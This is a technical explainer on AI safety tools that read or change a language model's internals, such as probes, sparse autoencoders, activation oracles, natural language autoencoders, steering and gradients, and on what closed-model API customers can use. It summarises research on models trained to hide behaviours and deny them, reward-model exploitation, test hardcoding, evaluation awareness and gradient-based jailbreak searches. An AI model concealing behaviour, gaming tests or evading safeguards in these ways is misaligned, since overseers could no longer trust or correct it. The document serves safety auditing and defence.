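# Safety tools that need access to a model's internals, and what closed-model customers can do without it

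## What does it mean to have access to a model's internals?

Having access to a model's internals means being able to read or change the numbers that a language model computes between receiving a text and producing a reply. Several safety techniques require this access. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of those numbers as input and estimates, for instance, whether a conversation concerns something harmful. Steering changes the model's behavior by adding chosen values to those numbers while the model runs. A company that has only the text of the conversation cannot use either technique.

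A model's internals are two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. The weights are the result of training. They define the model and stay the same from one request to the next, and whoever holds them can run, inspect and alter the model. The activations are the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, for each piece of text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells use of the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text and get text back. The main models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. A business that builds on a closed model therefore depends on another company for any technique that uses activations.

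### One token through the model

Suppose a bank runs a help assistant on a model that another company hosts. When a client types a question, the bank's software puts its own instructions in front of it and sends the whole text to the host. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives real sizes for an open-weight model, which make it easier to follow what happens to the text there. Closed models presumably work in a broadly similar way.

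The server first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. For each token in the text, the server looks up its embedding, a list of 2,880 numbers stored in the weights. The embedding is the starting value of a running total for that token. Every layer takes its input from this total and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream.

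The model has 36 layers, each in two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Each of its 64 heads compares a "query" computed from the current token with a "key" computed from each earlier one, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's information it adds to the current stream. The other part handles each token separately. In gpt-oss-120b it consists of 128 small networks, the "experts", of which a router picks four for each token. Write x₀ for the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ for what the two parts of layer k add. Then

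xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ, for k = 1 to 36.

So the stream after layer 20 is the embedding plus everything the first 20 layers added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, which helps explain why a tool that reads a single layer can detect so much.

After the last layer and a rescaling step, one more matrix from the weights turns the 2,880 numbers into 201,088 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The server converts the scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and draws one token. The logarithms of these probabilities are called logprobs. The server then appends the token to the text and runs the layers again for the next one. Many current models generate a reasoning trace, a text written before the answer, in the same way.

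If a provider served a model of this size only through an API, the view from each side would be roughly as follows.

| Stage | What exists | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The text of the request | Sees it | Sees it |
| Embedding | 2,880 numbers per token | Can see them | Sees nothing |
| Layers | 2,880 numbers per token after each of 36 layers, plus the workings of attention and experts | Can see nearly all of it | Sees nothing |
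| Logits | 201,088 scores for each new token | Can see them | A few top logprobs at most, often none |
| Reasoning trace | Sampled tokens | Sees it | Often only a summary |
| Answer | Sampled tokens | Sees it | Sees it |

Access to the items in the lower rows varies by provider and has tended to narrow. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests with reasoning on cannot ask for logprobs, and GPT-6 Astra always runs with reasoning on, so its users cannot get them. An article republished by O'Reilly describes the summaries given in place of full reasoning traces and calls such restrictions a policy choice, since the model produces the hidden material anyway.

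Access to the internals provides far more data than the output alone. For each token, the stream's values after each of the 36 layers total 103,680 numbers, while the customer gets one choice out of 201,088, which is less than 18 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of internal access, because most of those numbers have no bearing on safety and a long conversation contains much more information than a single token.

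"Can see" in the provider's column also needs a qualification, because serving software is built for speed and reuses the memory that held the activations almost at once. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the widely used open-source engine vLLM gives no access to important internal states by default. The paper presents a plug-in that adds it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies activations to a separate buffer on the graphics processor and moves them out in the background. The tool slowed offline batches by 0.4% to 6.8% and moderate online serving by about 6% on average. It could not capture everything, notably the attention patterns, because fast attention code never stores them in full. The link between the graphics processor and the rest of the machine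 also limits how much data can be moved out. At two bytes a number, the stream after every layer of gpt-oss-120b comes to about 207 kilobytes per token, or 2 gigabytes a second on a server that handles 10,000 tokens a second. A probe on one layer needs a thirty-sixth of that. When the data exceed the link's capacity, the operator has to slow the model down or drop some of the data.

At least one large provider already does this in production. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI says classifiers monitor its models' internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator.

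### Four kinds of access

The usual names for these differences come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took three terms over from security and software testing and added two of their own, outside-the-box access and de facto white-box access. De facto white-box access is a generous form of grey-box access, so there are four main kinds:

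- Black-box access lets a user design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information from inside, such as token probabilities or some activations.
- White-box access covers the whole system, with weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, which means to train the model further on new examples.
- Outside-the-box access is information about how the developer built and deploys the system. It includes documentation, source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

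Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds of access. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b has white-box access to it, but OpenAI's model card covers the training data in one short paragraph, and inspecting the weights won't recover the missing details. Conversely, a regulator could read a developer's complete test results without sending the model a prompt.

Black-box access has limits that more testing does not remove. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so a tester can find failures but cannot show that there are none. A tester also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a refusal looks the same to a deployer whether it came from the model or the filter. Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions, to illustrate what access to internals might add. If no classifier could tell from the model's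 activations whether a user had declared themselves conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against political pandering than any number of sample conversations. It still would not be proof, because a classifier that fails may simply be a poor one.

The grey-box category is awkward because it is so broad. Casper and colleagues count both sampling probabilities and "inner neuron activations" as grey-box information, and so do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A customer with five logprobs per token and a customer with the full residual stream would then both have grey-box access, although only the second could run a probe. For a deployer, the category matters less than which values it can access and what it is allowed to do with them.

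### Reading, writing and holding the weights

Ko and colleagues divide the uses of their plug-in by whether they change the model's internal states. In "passive programming", or read access, the software records those states and leaves the output alone. In "active programming", or write access, it alters them while the model runs, as steering does. One of their passive examples detects prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model processes. The detector measures how much attention selected heads give to the original instruction, and a low score suggests that the model is following something else.

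Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small demonstration of what write access can do in *NNsight and NDIF*. They gave the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and, at the last token, set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model continued with "lie" instead of "truth". They didn't change the weights or the prompt, and the next request would have run as usual.

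Some techniques need more than this, such as gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen result would change if each number in the system were changed slightly on its own. Computing it takes a backward pass through the layers, which isn't needed to answer an ordinary request. Researchers use gradients mainly to search for inputs that break a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights.

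Anyone who holds the weights can perform all of these operations, given the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a model with 530 billion weights that takes a terabyte of graphics memory to run. A customer doesn't need to hold the weights, though, because the provider can carry out the operation and send back the result. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API, so they changed weights they never possessed. Reading a model's internals requires much less than fine-tuning. A provider could run a probe on a customer's traffic and return a single score per conversation.

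Research services already work on this principle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment, and software turns it into a graph of operations with "getters", which take values out of the model's computation, and "setters", which put values in. The server inserts the graph into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Researchers can get gradients in the same way, and many people can use one copy of a model at once. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service with the same design. The vLLM plug-in also lets an operator set the steering vector and its strength for each request, so one customer's intervention need not affect another's.

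Casper and colleagues call this arrangement de facto white-box access, meaning the user can run any white-box procedure indirectly but cannot copy the weights. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Certain outputs, such as the products of weights and activations, may allow a patient user to reconstruct the weights, and Charnock and colleagues note that even logprobs can reveal a model's internal dimensions. NDIF avoids the problem because it serves models whose weights are already public. It is good evidence that remote reading and writing work, but it does less to show that a company with secrets to protect could offer the same freedom. Such a company would risk exposing much less if it offered only a fixed set of probes that return a score.

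### Who the parties are

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides an access decision into three parts: which aspect of the model it covers, what a person may do with that aspect, and which group gets permission. Four groups matter here. The provider hosts the model and sells access. The deployer, also called the customer, builds a product or an internal system on it, like the bank with its help assistant. The end user types the question and usually has no dealings with the provider. The auditor examines the model against some standard.

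Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds an AI system around a model bought from another company is a "downstream provider", according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's table of the Act's terms. Many businesses that are deployers in the ordinary sense are providers of some kind under the Act.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation they examine, from external auditors, who work for it under contract, and from third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which is roughly what an API customer already has.

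An auditor usually wants to know whether a model is safe enough to release or complies with a rule, and works for a limited time. Charnock and colleagues mention two outside evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A deployer, by contrast, runs the system every day, wants to know whether the current conversation is going wrong, and receives the complaint when it does. Providers build in some protections but leave others to the customer. In *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to the checks it runs on agents, OpenAI tells developers that monitoring can miss problems and that they should keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. Its alerts to customers describe at most the category of concern. A deployer of gpt-oss-120b has to supply more of the protection itself, as OpenAI warns in the model card, but can inspect any part of the model.

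An API customer deals with the provider under a commercial agreement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern the use of API keys, and the uses they list are submitting "Prompts" and generating "Outputs". An auditor can negotiate for more access, and a provider can grant it without much risk, because auditors are few and can sign confidentiality agreements, work on the provider's premises and submit to rules on conflicts of interest. A business and its competitor can both become API customers by accepting standard terms online.

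## Which safety techniques need internal access, and how much does each need?

Safety techniques range from ones that need no model access to ones that change the model's weights. The table gives the least access needed to use each technique, though building it can require more.

| Technique | Purpose | Least access | Could a provider run it for a customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Limit what the model can do | None | No need, since the limits belong in the customer's software |
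| Logging | Keep a record for later investigation | Outputs | No need |
| Text classifiers | Flag harmful requests and replies | Outputs | Yes, and the customer can too |
| Behavioral tests | Find bad behavior by trying many prompts | Outputs, and for some tests control of the raw prompt | Yes, and the customer can run the simpler ones |
| Reasoning-trace monitors | Flag warning signs in the text before the answer | Outputs, including the full trace | Yes |
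| Probability-guided attacks | Search for inputs that break safeguards | Logprobs | Yes |
| Probes | Score a conversation for one property | Read | Yes, returning a score |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | Show which concepts are active | Read | Yes, returning feature strengths |
| Activation oracles | Answer questions about activations | Read | Yes, for selected passages |
| Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | Describe activations in words | Read | Yes, for selected passages |
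| Steering | Change behavior during a run | Write | Yes, request by request |
| Attribution graphs | Trace what led to an output | Gradients | Yes, for a single transcript |
| Gradient-based attacks | Search for inputs that break safeguards, more efficiently | Gradients | Yes, reporting only the results |
| Fine-tuning tests | Bring out hidden abilities | Changed weights | Yes, on a separate copy |
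| Unlearning and other weight edits | Remove knowledge or behavior | Changed weights | Yes, on a separate copy |

### Techniques that work without internals

The bank with its help assistant can use several of these techniques today. It has the text of every exchange, so it can keep logs and run a classifier over requests and replies. It can also let the assistant look up a balance but not make a transfer. The bank's own software enforces that limit, so it holds even when the model misbehaves undetected. Reasoning-trace monitoring uses a second model to read the trace for signs of trouble. It doesn't require access to activations, but a customer who gets only a summary of the trace cannot do it properly.

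Behavioral tests can often uncover hidden behavior without access to a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each version and submitted ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. Its best result, 58.0%, came with a tool that wrote many varied openings and had the model continue them as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools also passed 50%. One supplied the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), and the other had the model write the user's next message. The gains came mainly on models that had learned their behavior from documents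 describing it. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

None of these tools uses the model's activations, so they count as black-box tools, but a customer may still lack them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, that model's API does not support prefilling. Anthropic's auditors, however, sampled user messages from the model during their investigation.

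### SAE features

A probe detects the one property its makers trained it for. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows yet what to look for. It is a network that approximates an activation h as a sum of a few items from a long learned list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero or positive. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for a given token. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and label the feature accordingly, for example "Russia" or "deliberate error".

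Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.6 and used it to track features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated on a fraction of the training transcripts. One class of evaluation-awareness features correctly flagged about one in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning (training by reward). These transcripts showed that the model tended to treat a few kinds of training environment as tests. In most of them, the model also wrote that it suspected a test, so a careful reader could have found them without the SAE, but with more effort.

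SAE feature labels still need interpretation. In AuditBench, SAE features helped the agent find one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but they gave little benefit over the whole benchmark. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed features about competitive-programming formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

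Training an SAE requires activations from a large body of text, and running it requires read access. A provider could train one and return the strengths of the features a customer cares about.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study, called the target. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, after the oracle's second layer:

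h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there.

The roughly one million training examples came from three sources. Some asked about the instructions behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant was told to use. Others were yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets. The rest had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage that produced the activations, a task that needs no human labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

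Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. Twenty of these models played the game Taboo, giving hints for a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique with internal access. Another group of models followed instructions hidden in encoded text. On that task the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier technique with internal access scored 52%, but plain prompting did better than both. On each of four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier technique that used internals, and on three of them they matched or beat the best technique of any kind.

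*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports much weaker results for the released Qwen3 oracles. Their answers were often too vague to check, and when a question required detail, the answers were confident but made up. The paper also identifies a confound it calls text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct nearby text from an activation and base its answer on that text, which anyone with the transcript could read. On three tasks where text inversion does not help, the oracles scored at or near chance. When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written it, an oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem.

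The scoring may explain part of this. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" regardless of the question. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle's answers were right half the time, which is chance. Yet ranking cases by the gap between its "Yes" and "No" scores put a sycophantic case above an honest one 83% of the time, so a user who saw those scores and set a sensible threshold would get a useful signal. Repeating questions also helps. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer.

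It is harder to catch an oracle reporting its own inference as the target model's. Anthropic gives the example of a target whose activations record several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. The oracle might draw that conclusion itself.

### Natural language autoencoders

A question put to an oracle can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with the question. Their NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer (AV) receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor (AR) receives only those paragraphs and tries to compute the original activation from them. Training minimizes the squared distance between the two vectors:

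L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the text that AV writes for h.

Nobody can label an activation with its true meaning, so training starts with substitute labels. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what a language model would be likely to use in predicting the next words. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for better reconstructions, with a penalty that kept its writing close to ordinary language. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average would recover 0%.

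Anthropic used this method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, but the tool wrote free-form explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present two of the same cases as NLA findings. In one, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. SAE features for deception were active, which raised the suspicion of a deliberate lie. Further analysis found that the model had computed 491 while processing the question, and that its answer drew more on that result than on the tool's. The NLA explanations mentioned deception, but not for the tokens before the false report, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

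In the other case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations referred to that language long before the reply began, and in one conversation they did so before there was any obvious clue. This led the team to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

The audits also looked for signs that the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts the rate at 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. Whether the model really saw a situation as a test can't be observed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model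 toward treating the situation as a test, and fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. The percentages mean little, because a transcript counts if any one of 50 sampled tokens gives a positive explanation. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test.

To test against a known answer, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, and to conceal this. An auditing agent succeeded if it found that motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. Without the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, and agents with other tools, including an SAE, less than 3%. The choice of layer mattered a good deal, since an NLA trained on a later layer revealed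 individual habits but not the motive. In this test, access to the training data helped more than access to the model's activations. Agents that could search the early training data often found the source almost at once, and an NLA gave them no further benefit.

### How NLA explanations go wrong

NLA explanations often contain false claims. One explanation, for a rhyme about a carrot, quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are right more often than details, and that claims are more reliable when they recur across neighboring tokens. A reader can check claims about the text against the transcript, but can't do the same for claims about what the model was planning.

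*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the problem to the training objective. Reconstruction rewards text that singles out the right activation, and a text can do that while misdescribing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested something close to this by using an NLA's own reconstructor to judge explanations. The NLA's explanation of an activation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which, with 35 pairs from a single NLA, is statistically compatible with the 50% expected by chance. The test also assumed that the original explanations were true, and covered only claims that the transcript can settle, which should be the easy ones.

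Better training helps natural language autoencoders (NLAs) somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the explanations became vague. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds of training, but some fell later. Nothing they tried made the NLA better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

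The computation NLAs require limits what a provider could offer. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. But a provider might not have to repeat this for every customer's fine-tuned model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

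Using an existing oracle or NLA requires only read access to the target's activations. To build theirs, however, both teams started from copies of the target's weights. An outsider who could read a closed model's activations but not copy its weights would have to start from a different model, which would first need to learn how the target represents information.

### Why gradients need more than read access

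Read access shows the values the model computed, but a gradient also depends on how the later layers respond to a change in them. Take a model with 36 layers, and let s be the logit of some possible next token and x₂₀ the stream at the last token after layer 20. By the chain rule,

∂s/∂x₂₀ = ∂s/∂x₃₆ · ∂x₃₆/∂x₃₅ · … · ∂x₂₁/∂x₂₀

Every factor depends on the weights, so read access alone gives all the x's but none of the factors. Someone with write access can estimate the factors slowly by changing one number in the stream by a small amount, running the remaining layers and measuring how far s moves. For a stream of 2,880 numbers, that takes 2,880 runs for one token at one layer. A single backward pass through the weights gives the factors for all tokens and layers.

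Attribution graphs use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. One such graph explained the false tool report by showing that a feature for "ends in 91" from the model's earlier calculation outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. A provider could produce a graph for a single disputed transcript and give it to the customer.

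The other main use is adversarial testing. With images, an attacker can follow the gradient directly and adjust each pixel a little. Text comes in whole tokens, so the attacker uses gradients to pick promising substitutions, tests them and repeats. Casper and colleagues note that this can find gibberish-looking strings that human testers would almost never come up with. Testers can also attack the activations directly, which sometimes exposes a failure that is hard to trigger with text.

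Testers without gradients can still run weaker versions of the search. Logprobs show whether a change of wording has made a forbidden reply more likely, even while the model still refuses. With outputs alone, an attacker can develop a prompt on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began that way, so withholding gradients slows attackers but doesn't stop them. A provider that didn't want to give customers gradients could run the gradient-based search itself, using the customer's instructions and tools, and report how often it succeeded.

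### Techniques that change the weights

Some tests ask what a model could do after further training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability often survives, and a small number of new examples can bring it back. Fine-tuning tests look for such abilities. They compute the gradient for the weights w and apply many small updates,

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the error on the new examples and η the step size. No amount of reading replaces this, because the behavior in question appears only once the weights have changed.

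Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. On three tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, later versions of Opus 4.6 scored worse than earlier ones because they refused so often. The helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly. A tester with access only to the versions that refused could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to do the tasks.

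Researchers can also use retraining to check whether reasoning traces contain hidden information. Anthropic fine-tuned the base model of Opus 4.6 on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, once with the original traces and once with paraphrases. Paraphrasing would have destroyed most of any useful information carried by punctuation or word choice, but the two versions did about equally well on a mathematics competition. The result covers only mathematics, but it supports the use of trace monitors. A customer who relies on such a monitor could not have run the test.

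Weight edits are meant to last. Unlearning, for example, trains a model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as methods for making a virus more dangerous, and as well as before on everything else. A common form of the objective is

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Other methods look for the weights behind a particular fact or behavior and alter them directly. Read access can help to find the right place. Unlike steering, an edit stays in the weights, and whoever copies them gets the edited model. Since fine-tuning can revive abilities that developers tried to remove, a serious test of unlearning needs fine-tuning access as well.

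A provider can keep one customer's changes separate by using an adapter, a pair of small matrices, B and A, whose product the server adds to a large weight matrix W, giving W′ = W + BA. For a matrix of 2,880 by 2,880 numbers, an adapter of rank 64 holds about 4% as many numbers as the original. Sheshadri and colleagues used adapters of that rank to implant all their hidden behaviors. Letting customers train freely is dangerous for the provider, because they can also train the safeguards away.

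### What depends on the weights, and what on an interface

Gradient methods, fine-tuning and weight edits all require computing with the model's weights, and so far building oracles and NLAs has required it too. A customer who doesn't hold the weights could ask the provider to run these jobs, but the provider would have good reason to limit them, because unrestricted use could help someone defeat the model's safeguards.

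Probes, SAE features and steering depend much less on access to the weights. They read or change activations in a computation the provider is already running, and customers of a closed model can't use them because they have no interface for it. The same is true of an oracle or NLA that the provider has already built, though each answer costs more. Full reasoning traces, logprobs and prefilling need even less access, because they involve only text and probabilities that the server already handles.

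A customer using an interface of this kind still depends on the provider. A bank that receives a probe score has to trust that the provider ran the right probe on the right model and reported the result correctly. If the bank ran its own probe on an open-weight model, it could inspect the probe, retrain it and rerun it on last month's conversations.

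## How does an activation probe work, and how well does it perform in production?

An activation probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run probes on their own closed models. Their published results mainly cover people using a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a probe that works there might not beat a text filter on a bank's own problems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, describing how Anthropic screens Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

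### Building a linear probe

The developer starts with a large set of exchanges, each made up of a user's messages and the model's reply. Each exchange has a label y, which is 1 if it contains something the model should have refused and 0 if it is harmless. The developer runs each exchange through the model and collects the activations at every token t in a list, ψₜ. For gpt-oss-120b, ψₜ would hold 2,880 numbers if the probe used one layer, or 103,680 if it used all 36 layers with their lists joined end to end.

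The probe consists of a list W, with one weight for each of those numbers, and a constant b. It computes

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

To compute Wᵀψₜ, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. Adding b gives the logit zₜ, which can be any number, and the function σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only three activations, with W = (1.5, 1, −2) and b = −4. A token with activations (2, −1, 0) would get a logit of 3 − 1 + 0 − 4 = −2 and a score of 0.12. A token with activations (4, 1, 0) would get a logit of 3 and a score of 0.95.

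Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

BCE(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is small when the score agrees with the label and very large when the probe is confident and wrong. The model's own weights stay as they are, and training needs no gradients from it, so read access is enough to build a linear probe as well as to run one.

The developer then picks a threshold and flags any exchange that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also stops more harmless ones. To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

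### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Chatbots usually show a reply as the model generates it. A monitor that waited for the full reply would often act after the user had read the harmful part, so the probe scores every token as it arrives. Scoring unfinished text causes two problems that a classifier of finished texts does not have, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to address both.

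The first problem is that a reply can have thousands of tokens, and a single score above the threshold is enough to stop it. Even if stray high scores are very rare, a long harmless reply will sometimes contain one. The probe therefore averages its logits over the last M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 20, the average is −2.5 and the score is 0.08. Without the averaging, that one token would score almost exactly 1. Sixteen tokens in a row with a logit of 3 average 3, so the probe still responds to steady evidence. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

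In production, the server uses a running average in place of the window. Its usual form is eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁, where α sets how quickly old scores fade. The server then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The other problem comes from the labels, which apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge unfinished ones. Take two exchanges that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. Their labels are 1 and 0. With ordinary training, the best the probe can do on the shared paragraph is a score of 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave each position a weight that depends on how suspicious the probe already is there:

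L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The constant τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. For example, if an exchange has three positions with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 2, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. The table shows the loss for this exchange under each scheme.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
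|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

With equal weights, the harmful exchange produces the larger loss because the probe gave low scores to the exchange's harmless opening. Softmax weighting almost removes that penalty and triples the penalty for a false alarm. This weighting suits a streaming monitor, where one false alarm blocks the rest of the reply.

Each change alone reduced the number of harmful answers that got through in tests, and using both worked best. Performance was not very sensitive to the rest of the training setup. The probe needed only about a quarter of the training exchanges, and graded labels from a larger classifier worked about as well as plain ones.

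### What a probe costs

A text classifier of the usual kind is a second language model, and it has to process the whole exchange from the beginning. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. Its own work is one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer:

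2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token, so even a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The dimensions in this example seem wrong. Gemma 3 27B is usually listed with 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the probe would need 666,624 operations per token. The small text classifier would then need 12,000 times as many operations as the probe instead of 21,000 times, so the correction makes no practical difference.

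Moving activations off the graphics processor can take longer than the probe's arithmetic. Running the probe on the same processor avoids most of this transfer, because only the score has to be moved off. Cunningham and colleagues found that, when training probes, saving activations and loading them back took so long that it was better to recompute them by running the model again.

### Probes and text classifiers make different mistakes

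Cunningham and colleagues measured accuracy on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, who try to get a model to give harmful answers so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges. It did better than a very small text classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would inconvenience a customer that runs a laboratory.

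The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less about which exchanges were most suspicious than the two text classifiers did. All were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe's input is the guarded model's own processing of the text, which may include information that is hard for a text classifier to extract from the words alone.

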